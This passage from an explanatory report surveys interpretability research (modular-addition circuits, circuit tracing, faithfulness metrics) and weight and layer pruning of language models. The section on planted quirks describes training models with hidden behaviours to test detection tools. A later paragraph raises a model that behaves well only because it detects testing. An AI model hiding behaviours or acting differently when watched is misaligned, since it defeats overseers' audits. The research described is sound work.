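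| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that match the key frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) | 0.00000012 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without those ten directions. Keeping only the key frequencies in its output reduces the loss by 70%, apparently because the rest of the output was noise. The explanation therefore does the task slightly better than the full network, but it isn't an exact description, which would have to include the noise.

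The account also explained why the network memorised its training pairs early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the key frequencies at each stage of training, and found that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, which the ordinary loss curves didn't show. The sudden improvement came later, as the network shed what it had memorised.

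This is among the best explanations of a trained network, but it still has gaps. The formulas accounted for most of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but not in the other 79. Nanda and colleagues also say that analyzing this one small network on one task took a lot of manual effort.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks on remainders after division by 59, and concluded that some of them used a different method. In these networks, each attention head gave each token a fixed share of its attention, whatever the input. Such a network can't easily multiply a cosine for one number by a cosine for the other, as the clock method requires, but it can average two points.

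On a twelve-hour clock, 9 and 5, 11 and 3, and 12 and 2 all add up to 2, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line that joins 1 and 7. To get the sum, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

The method has a weakness that can be used to test whether a network uses it. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't identify the answer. The pizza formula multiplies each clock score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where w is the angle per step, so the network should be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in one of their networks. For each circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

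Researchers can't expect an explanation of one network to carry over to another if networks this similar learn different algorithms, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that these networks don't. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and studied all the neurons of each frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Adding two points on a circle produces this pattern. Even the supposed clock network responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

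*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, you can recover a number from its remainders after dividing it by several different numbers. In one pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 responded to numbers about 4 apart, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one.

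Modular addition is probably the most thoroughly studied computation in the field, and researchers are still revising what the neurons do. Nanda and colleagues fitted their neurons with formulas that multiply sines and cosines of the inputs a and b. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, later work found that plain sums fit first-layer neurons better. The original account predicted the network's outputs extremely well, but that evidently didn't settle how the network computes the intermediate steps.

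### Adding months in a language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Although the model arranges the months in a circle, it doesn't find the answer by rotating August halfway round.

They showed this by patching between different kinds of question. They first searched for the part of the last token's activation that carries the result. When they copied this part from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month.

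The same method shows where some mistakes come from. The model gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. In 63% of interventions on months questions it had answered incorrectly, the patched activation produced the correct sum (for this example, 10 + 20 = 30). So in many of these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons form groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal addition, and none is 12, the period that a 12-month cycle would need. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

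This is an impressive result for a model with 8 billion weights, but the sufficiency test covers only one of its 32 MLPs, with the rest of the network running normally. Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how the model turns 14 into February. They also had to make the number circles ten times their usual size to steer the answer through them, which suggests that other information contributes to the answer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives some further evidence that the circles matter, since fine-tuning sharpened the existing ones at layer 18.

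The result also shows that researchers can find a real circle or curve in a model's activations and still make a sensible but wrong guess about what the model does with it, as happened with the circle of months.

### Replacing the parts that nobody can read

Feucht and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had a good idea of what to look for. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more general method. They replace the model's MLPs with parts that people can interpret, then trace how those parts produce a given word.

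The new parts come from a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a few features, while a transcoder reads the vector that goes into an MLP and uses a few features to predict what comes out. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues chose, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there are

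a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features at layers 1 to ℓ write to it. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement matched the original's top next-token prediction in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time on the harder cases is a poor substitute for the original.

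The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt. They measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output at every point, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the rescaling steps and the attention patterns, which are the shares of attention that each head gives to earlier tokens. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way inside.

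This helps because the influences between features now add up. If a feature has strength 2 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions, from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the N and asked it to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed into features for writing that word's first letter, and these feed into a feature for writing "DAG".

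A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which a person then has to group by hand into a diagram like the one for "DAG".

To test a graph, the researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the changes generally went in the expected direction, with some deviations. This evidence matters because the corrected copy could reach the right output by a route the original doesn't take.

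The graphs leave out quite a lot:

- They show what information an attention head moved, but because the patterns are frozen, they don't show why it looked where it did. In the acronym example, "National" hardly appears to matter, perhaps because its main effect is on attention.
- The error terms have no incoming arrows, so whatever they contain is unexplained.
- Each graph covers one prompt. The transcoder's weights apply to every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found that these were often harder to read, because unrelated features interfere with each other.

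According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of research notes, Anthropic's graphs yielded satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts and are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. The worked examples researchers publish are naturally the successes. Anthropic itself says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts the graphs.

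### When more than one explanation fits

Any claim that a circuit is faithful depends on how the researcher switched off the other parts. For example, the larger-of-two network from the start of this report outputs b plus the neuron's value. On the inputs (5, 3) and (3, 5), the neuron's values are 2 and 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives outputs of 3 and 5, while setting it to its average of 1 gives 4 and 6. The right answer is 5 both times, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50% with the neuron at zero and to 0% with it at its average. The order reverses under mean squared error, which is 2 with the neuron at zero and 1 with it at its average.

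The same thing happens in real networks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the scores of published circuits were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices of this kind. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The choice of ablation mattered little when Nanda and colleagues removed a connection they considered unimportant from their network. The loss rose to 0.00000091 with one ablation and 0.00000073 with the other, and accuracy didn't change with either.

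A deeper problem is that a network may have several circuits that pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that the same circuit could have several interpretations. For example, "exactly one of two switches is on" could be computed as "at least one is on, and not both", or as "only the left one is on, or only the right one is". Both always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

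One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. This seems reasonable for many practical purposes, but it is less satisfying if the explanations disagree about what the network would do in an untested situation.

Sun and Toneva instead ask whether researchers can tell if two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts outside the circuit for the task, then compares internal representations. If the networks work differently, a variant should resemble its own original more than it resembles the other network. If they work in the same way, the variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, runs from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second.

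Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, although all the networks were at least 96% accurate. They then used the Ann-and-Bob kind of task on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Congruity averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier work had also found different circuits in the two families. Within Pythia, a model with 160 million weights matched one with 2.8 billion.

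If this holds up more widely, researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one. But to make the variants, they must already know which parts lie outside the circuit, so the method depends on the circuit-finding techniques whose reliability is in doubt. Sun and Toneva also can't explain why two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

### Looking for behaviour that somebody planted

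Nobody fully knows how a real model works inside, so many researchers train a model to do something odd and check whether their techniques can uncover the planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 such models, each with about a billion weights. Some stated false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food in their answers, and some brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.

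The researchers planted each behaviour in seven different ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then compared four techniques:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- steering with the average difference between the altered model's activations and the original's
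- the logit lens, which converts activations directly into word probabilities
- the Jacobian lens

They tried sparse autoencoders too, but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

A technique's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in the directly trained models. When the researchers trained a new model to imitate the altered one, the average fell to 16%, or to about 6% if the imitated model had learned the quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice, also tended to make it harder to find. No training method consistently made the behaviour easiest or hardest to find across quirks and techniques.

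The techniques generally did best when they could compare the altered model with the original, which someone auditing a new frontier model often doesn't have. The study used small models with harmless quirks, and it tested only whether techniques could detect a behaviour, not whether they could explain the circuit behind it. Its results are still a good reason to distrust a technique that has succeeded on only one kind of planted behaviour.

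### Is full reverse engineering the right goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that trying to explain networks from their smallest parts upwards is a mistake. They see large models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it short enough for a person to grasp. They also point out that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They would rather study a model from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns of activity spread across the network.

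A large network can have a short explanation. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has more than 200,000 weights, and its algorithm fits on a page. But that network performs modular addition, which has a short solution, and predicting human text presumably doesn't. Sun and Toneva note that interpreting a network is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for its task by hand. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that does what a language model does, so explaining one completely would be very hard.

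Nanda has moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind say they now start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable proxy task for it. They then try the simplest method that might work, such as a linear probe, a well-chosen prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more elaborate methods only if that fails. They changed their approach partly because sparse autoencoders performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

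With this programme, researchers can tell fairly quickly whether they are making progress. But the programme is only as good as its stand-in tasks, and Szablewski and colleagues' results show how misleading these can be. A team could become very good only at finding quirks planted in one particular way. Barez and colleagues list this issue of "proxy fidelity" among the field's open problems.

Others still want a fuller understanding. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in networks trained to have few nonzero weights, and that it would be premature to give up. Useful tools also may not be enough, because a model might behave well in every test either because it has learned to behave well or because it can detect that it is being tested. Its outputs would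 be the same in both cases, and a probe trained on examples of known misbehaviour might miss a kind nobody had thought of.

On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, since both deal with complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. Biologists have explained how blood carries oxygen, and that explanation is useful even though they haven't explained everything else about the body.

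Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on its purpose. Feucht and colleagues traced a wrong answer about months to the conversion step without understanding the rest of Llama, and someone who wanted to fix that error could start there. Ruling out a hidden plan in a model would also require knowing what the unexplained parts do, including the error terms and attention patterns that attribution graphs leave out. No current method can provide that knowledge for a large model.

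## How many weights can be removed from a trained network?

Researchers can set a weight to zero and measure the effect without understanding what the weight does. They have pruned networks this way since the 1980s, and can now remove half the weights of a very large language model with little effect on its average scores. Scores drop more in smaller models. Recent claims of removing 90% of the weights look much weaker when the pruned model's scores are compared with the original's.

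These figures are all for unstructured pruning, the removal of single weights.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, ignoring how strongly the loss depends on each weight. At the end of training the slope of the loss is roughly zero, so the loss's sensitivity to a weight depends mainly on the curvature, H, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. Setting a weight w to zero then raises the loss by about ½Hw².

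| Weight w | Curvature H | Predicted rise in loss, ½Hw² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1, which would raise the loss ten times as much as removing the weight of 1.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by their predicted effect on the loss, and tested the idea on a network that read handwritten digits. For simplicity, they treated each weight separately. But removing one weight often matters less if the others can change to make up for it. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, took this into account with a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. It uses the full table H, which also records how pairs of weights interact. If the method removes weight q, then

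change in all the weights = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹
rise in loss = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that usually rise and fall together, with a weight of 1 on each, and that H has an entry of 1 for each weight and 0.9 for the pair. Removing the first weight raises the loss by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the second weight rises to 1.9 at the same time, its input stands in for the missing one, and the loss rises by only 0.095.

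Hassibi and Stork warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for a low error. On a tiny network that computes "one or the other but not both", only their method, of the three, always removed the right weights. They also pruned a network for NETtalk, the task of turning written English into speech sounds, to 1,560 weights, whereas earlier researchers had used 18,000.

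The full table is impractical for a large network, since 7 billion weights would require about 49 billion billion entries. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, takes almost no computation, and further training can repair much of the damage. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues pruned image classifiers this way, retrained the remaining weights and repeated the process. They reduced AlexNet to about a ninth of its weights and VGG-16 to about a thirteenth, without losing accuracy.

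### Pruning a language model in one shot

Retraining a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked for methods that prune it in one shot, with no training afterwards. Magnitude pruning worked very badly for this. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried it on OPT-175B, an open-weight model with 175 billion weights. It could remove only about 10% of them before the model got noticeably worse. Removing 50% raised the model's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000.

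Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, give a likely reason. In language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few entries of the activation vectors are roughly 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these entries can matter more than a large weight on an ordinary input. Their method, Wanda, therefore gives each weight the score

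|w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the weight's input on some sample text (the square root of the sum of squares). For each neuron, it removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Wanda is close to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time. If the loss is half the squared change in the neuron's output, then a weight w with input x has H = x², and the predicted rise from removing it is ½(wx)². In the first example, the weight of 0.1 with H = 100 would have an input of 10 and contribute 1 to the output. The weight of 1 with H = 0.1 would have an input of about 0.32 and contribute 0.32. Wanda would correctly remove the second weight, since it contributes less.

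An experiment on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, suggests that much of the performance lost to magnitude pruning comes from ignoring the inputs. The dense model had a perplexity of 5.68. When Sun and colleagues removed the smallest half of the weights in each layer, the perplexity rose to 17.29. When they compared weights only with others that had the same input, so that differences between inputs couldn't affect the ranking, it rose only to 8.86. With Wanda, it rose to 7.26.

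Frantar and Alistarh's method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the surviving weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. To make this affordable, it prunes one layer at a time. If W is a layer's table of weights and X is the layer's inputs on some sample text, the method looks for a sparse table Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

The relevant H now depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every neuron in the layer. But each neuron loses different weights, and finding the best adjustment for each would require a separate large calculation. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights on inputs it hasn't reached yet, so all the neurons can share the same sequence of calculations. In the layers that Frantar and Alistarh checked, the error was typically about 20% higher than with the best adjustment, but the method could prune a 175-billion-weight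 model in about four hours on one GPU.

OPT-175B with half its weights removed had a perplexity of 8.21 on the main test text, slightly better than the original's 8.35. It was slightly worse than the original on two other collections of text, so the improvement probably doesn't mean much. Removing half the weights of the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million, raised its perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models are easier to prune because they have more weights than they need.

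Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT when half the weights are removed, even though it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. On LLaMA-7B, Wanda's perplexity was 7.26 and SparseGPT's was 7.22. So the trained model already contains a fairly good network half its size. This finding resembles the "lottery ticket" hypothesis about small networks inside large ones.

Someone who wants a smaller model could also use one that was small to begin with. In Sun and colleagues' results, pruning had a slight advantage, at least for large models. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed averaged 66.67% on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.38% for the dense LLaMA-30B. LLaMA-2-13B with half its weights removed also beat the dense LLaMA-2-7B on the benchmarks, by 60.83% to 59.71%, but its perplexity was worse, at 5.56 compared with 5.12.

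### Why one-shot pruning stops working

Beyond 50 or 60% sparsity, one-shot methods get worse quickly. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2Prune*, report these average benchmark scores for models pruned with SparseGPT:

| Sparsity | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64.4% | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.4% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 55.3% | 70.1% | 55.4% |
| 70% | 44.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
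| 80% | 36.2% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

The limit depends on the model. The 70-billion-weight model loses almost nothing at 50% and little at 60%, while the two smaller models lose 4 or 5 points at 50%. LLaMA-3-8B is slightly larger than LLaMA-2-7B but loses more at every level. This may be because Meta trained it on much more text, which could leave fewer unneeded weights, though these results can't confirm that.

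In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) blame pruning layer by layer. No sparse layer reproduces the original outputs exactly, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. As a crude illustration, suppose a network has 32 layers and pruning makes each layer's output 1% too large. The final output is then 37% too large (1.01³² ≈ 1.37). If each layer's output is 5% too large, the final output is 376% too large (1.05³² ≈ 4.76). Increasing each layer's error fivefold therefore increases the final error about tenfold. Errors in a real network can partly cancel out, but they can also build up in this way.

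Matching each layer's original output is also a different goal from preserving the network's performance. It treats all errors of the same size alike, although some barely affect the predicted word and others change it. It rules out sparse networks that might work well with intermediate values quite different from the dense network's. After pruning an early layer, the method can't change that layer to help a later one.

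Another weakness of methods like SparseGPT is that they evaluate a weight by its inputs on a small sample of text, and those inputs can be quite different when somebody uses the model for another task. Xiong and colleagues' method allows for such shifts and adjusts the surviving attention weights only where this helps. At 70% sparsity, it improved LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 29.62 with SparseGPT to 21.10, but the dense model's perplexity is 5.12.

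### Pruning the whole model at once

Lee and colleagues' own method, ELSA, drops the layer-by-layer goal. (One of them, Dan Alistarh, also co-wrote SparseGPT.) ELSA tries to solve

minimise f(x) subject to ‖x‖₀ ≤ k

where x is the list of all the model's prunable weights, f is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and ‖x‖₀ is the number of weights that aren't zero. To reach 90% sparsity, k would be a tenth of the total.

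Ordinary training can't easily solve this, because it moves weights by small steps and has no way to decide which of them should be exactly zero. ELSA uses an older optimisation technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the job between two copies of the weights. One copy, x, can take any values, and training keeps its loss low. The other, z, always has at most k nonzero entries. A third list, u, keeps a running total of the differences between the two. The method repeats three updates:

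x ← the weights that minimise f(x) + (λ/2)‖x − z + u‖²
z ← x + u, with all but the k most important entries set to zero
u ← u + x − z

The first update trains x with an added penalty that pulls it towards the sparse copy, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The second does the pruning, which keeps only the most important entries. Basic ADMM treats the largest entries as the most important. ELSA instead measures importance as in Optimal Brain Damage, multiplying each squared entry by an estimate of its curvature, which the training algorithm already calculates. The third update strengthens the pull on any weight where the two copies still differ.

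Suppose λ is 1 and we can keep only one of the two weights from the first example. One weight is 0.1, with a curvature of 100, and the other is 1, with a curvature of 0.1.

- The pruning step compares 100 × 0.1² = 1 with 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 and keeps the first weight, so z = (0.1, 0).
- The copies now disagree about the second weight by 1, so u = (0, 1).
- In the next training step, the loss pulls the second weight towards 1 and the penalty pulls it towards −1. It ends up at −0.82.
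- Over the next two rounds it moves to −0.07 and then −0.01, while the first weight stays at 0.1.

In a real network, other weights would change at the same time to make up for the loss of the second one. Some of these would be in other layers, which a layer-by-layer method can't adjust.

Lee and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth enough and λ is large enough, a small step of a standard kind can't improve any point the method converges to. That point may still not be the best sparse network, which would take impractically long to find.

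They compared ELSA with several other methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The perplexities below are for C4, a collection of web text, and the scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Sparsity | SparseGPT perplexity | ELSA perplexity | SparseGPT score | ELSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7.26 | 7.26 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 50% | 9.23 | 9.81 | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| 60% | 12.93 | 11.34 | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 70% | 30.94 | 14.08 | 41.4% | 46.2% |
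| 80% | 100.8 | 19.56 | 32.2% | 40.4% |
| 90% | 864.5 | 23.14 | 32.5% | 38.5% |

ELSA has no clear advantage at 50% sparsity, but at 90% its perplexity is 37 times lower than SparseGPT's. The comparison somewhat favors ELSA, which trained on 32,768 samples of text, while SparseGPT used 128 and did no training. So Lee and colleagues also pruned the model with Wanda and retrained all the surviving weights on the same amount of text as ELSA. Wanda alone gave a perplexity of about 10,000, and retraining reduced this to 34.87. Ordinary retraining can therefore account for most of the gap between ELSA and the one-shot methods, though ELSA's perplexity of 23.14 is about a third lower still.

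Another of their experiments supports the criticism of matching the dense model's internal values. They pruned OPT-125M to 90% sparsity, training it either to predict the next token or to reproduce the dense model's activations, and varied the amount of text. Reproducing activations worked better with little text but soon stopped improving as they added more, while predicting the next token kept improving.

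### What is left at 90%

Lee and colleagues say that they can remove almost 90% of a language model's weights "without significant performance degradation". This is hard to accept for LLaMA-2-7B, whose perplexity rises from 7.26 to 23.14. The typical probability it gives to the right next token therefore falls from about 14% to about 4%. The pruned model still has nearly 700 million nonzero weights, but OPT-125M, an older dense model with 125 million, does nearly as well, with a perplexity of 26.56. The comparison is only rough, since the two models divide text into tokens differently.

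The benchmark scores look worse once we allow for guessing, which would average about 36%. Four of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that mostly have four options, and the other three have two. The dense model beats guessing by 24 points and the 90% sparse model by about 3.

On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the ELSA models scored exactly 52.71% at 70%, 80% and 90% sparsity. Several models pruned by other methods got the same score, which suggests that they all gave the same answer to every question. Something similar seems to have happened on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where many of the other pruned models scored exactly 37.83%. Always giving the opposite answer would score 62.17%, more than ELSA's 57.25% at 90% sparsity.

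The ELSA model keeps some ability at 90% sparsity. It got 41% on an easy set of school science questions, compared with 76% for the dense model and at most 27% for the other methods. So ELSA is a large improvement on earlier methods at high sparsity, but the claim of little degradation only makes sense relative to them. Particular abilities can also degrade more than an average score suggests.

More training might help considerably. ELSA's 32,768 samples contain about 67 million tokens, which is very little for a language model, and pruning took under two hours on four GPUs. Sun and colleagues retrained LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity for up to three days on four GPUs. The pruned model's perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the dense model's 5.68, and its average benchmark score rose from 54.2% to 58.2%, against the dense model's 60.0%.

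Another result also suggests that Lee and colleagues haven't reached the limit at 90%. LLaMA-2-13B kept almost twice as many weights as LLaMA-2-7B but scored slightly lower, at 37.4%. Its perplexity was also higher, though the paper lists it as 25.07 in one place and 27.84 in another. The larger model should be able to do at least as well with more weights, so better settings or longer training would presumably help.

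Lee and colleagues also tested newer models. At 90% sparsity, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 11.32 to 48.69, a larger relative rise than LLaMA-2-7B's, and Gemma-2-2B's rose from 13.16 to 44.93. At 70% sparsity, LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 29.09, compared with 98.35 for SparseGPT. They pruned Gemma-2-27B to 90% sparsity with a version of ELSA that needs less memory, and the resulting perplexity was about a quarter of the next best method's. Xiong and colleagues tested their own method on models including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All of these models are small next to the leading commercial ones, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to those.

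### How much memory pruning saves

The made-up layer at the start of this report needed 9 bits per original weight after losing half its 16-bit weights, because it also needed a mask, one bit per weight, to mark which ones remained. With a share s of the weights removed, the average cost is

1 + 16(1 − s) bits

Pruning alone compresses a model more than 4-bit quantization only when sparsity is above 81%. At that sparsity, even ELSA more than doubles LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity.

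Lee and colleagues measured the memory use and speed of their pruned LLaMA-2-7B on a consumer graphics card, using software designed for sparse models. The software stores the model in its own format instead of using a simple mask.

| Sparsity | Bits per original weight, with a mask | Saving predicted from the mask | Measured memory saving | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1.78 times | 1.53 times | 1.33 times |
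| 70% | 5.8 | 2.76 times | 2.42 times | 1.93 times |
| 90% | 2.6 | 6.15 times | 4.60 times | 2.56 times |
| 95% | 1.8 | 8.89 times | 7.80 times | 3.98 times |

The measured savings are smaller than simple arithmetic predicts, because pruning usually skips some parts of a model, such as its table of token vectors, and a running program also needs memory for other things. At 90% sparsity, the model's memory use fell from 13,596 MB to 2,918 MB, less than a factor of 5. Quantization to 4 bits would ideally save a factor of 4, and Dutta and colleagues' comparisons suggest that it usually harms accuracy much less than pruning does. Someone who only wants to fit a model into less memory should therefore try quantization first.

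A network can also be both pruned and quantized. A model with half its weights removed and the rest stored in 4 bits needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits per original weight, the same as quantizing everything to 3 bits. Frantar and Alistarh compared these options on OPT-175B. Perplexity was 8.29 for the combination, 8.68 for 3-bit quantization and 8.35 for the dense model. So for saving memory, pruning may be most useful as an addition to quantization, when quantizing below 4 bits would do too much damage.

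### Why fewer weights don't always mean a faster model

A chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number unless the hardware or software skips the step. GPUs are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers at once, which makes it hard to skip zeros scattered at random. Skipping them can be easier on ordinary processors. Frantar and Alistarh ran OPT-2.7B on an 18-core Intel processor with special software, and the model was 1.82 times faster with 50% of its weights set to zero and 2.16 times faster with 60%.

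The software that Lee and colleagues used does speed up a GPU, at least when the GPU is generating text for one user. The GPU then has to read the whole model from memory for every new token, and a smaller model takes less time to read.

Many Nvidia GPUs also have built-in support for a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. For example, suppose a neuron has the weights

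0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02

and all its inputs are equally large. The best way to keep half of them is to keep 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The 2:4 pattern requires two from each group, so it has to remove 0.7 and keep the 0.1 in the second group.

This pattern can double the speed of a multiplication in theory. Frantar and Alistarh measured speedups of 1.54 to 1.79 times on single layers of OPT-175B. The speedup for a whole model is smaller because the pattern doesn't speed up all of the model's work. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B ran 1.24 times faster, taking 251 milliseconds instead of 312.

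Without retraining, the 2:4 pattern makes LLaMA-7B much worse. Pruning half its weights with SparseGPT raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.22 when the weights could come from anywhere, and to 11.00 with the 2:4 pattern. Sun and colleagues found that models pruned to this pattern generally did worse than smaller dense models with a similar number of weights. The largest models lose less, and OPT-175B's perplexity only rose from 8.35 to 8.74. Removing whole layers or attention heads leaves a smaller dense model that any GPU can run faster, so it doesn't need special hardware.

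## Can whole layers, attention heads or experts be removed?

Removing a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B makes it generate text 1.3 times faster on an ordinary GPU and cuts its memory use from 15.0 GB to 11.7 GB, according to Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. With some further training, the smaller model does nearly as well as the original on multiple-choice tests, but much worse at mathematics and programming. In models that contain many interchangeable "experts", removing half of the experts can do almost the opposite, lowering multiple-choice scores while preserving programming ability.

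### Why a model can run with a layer missing

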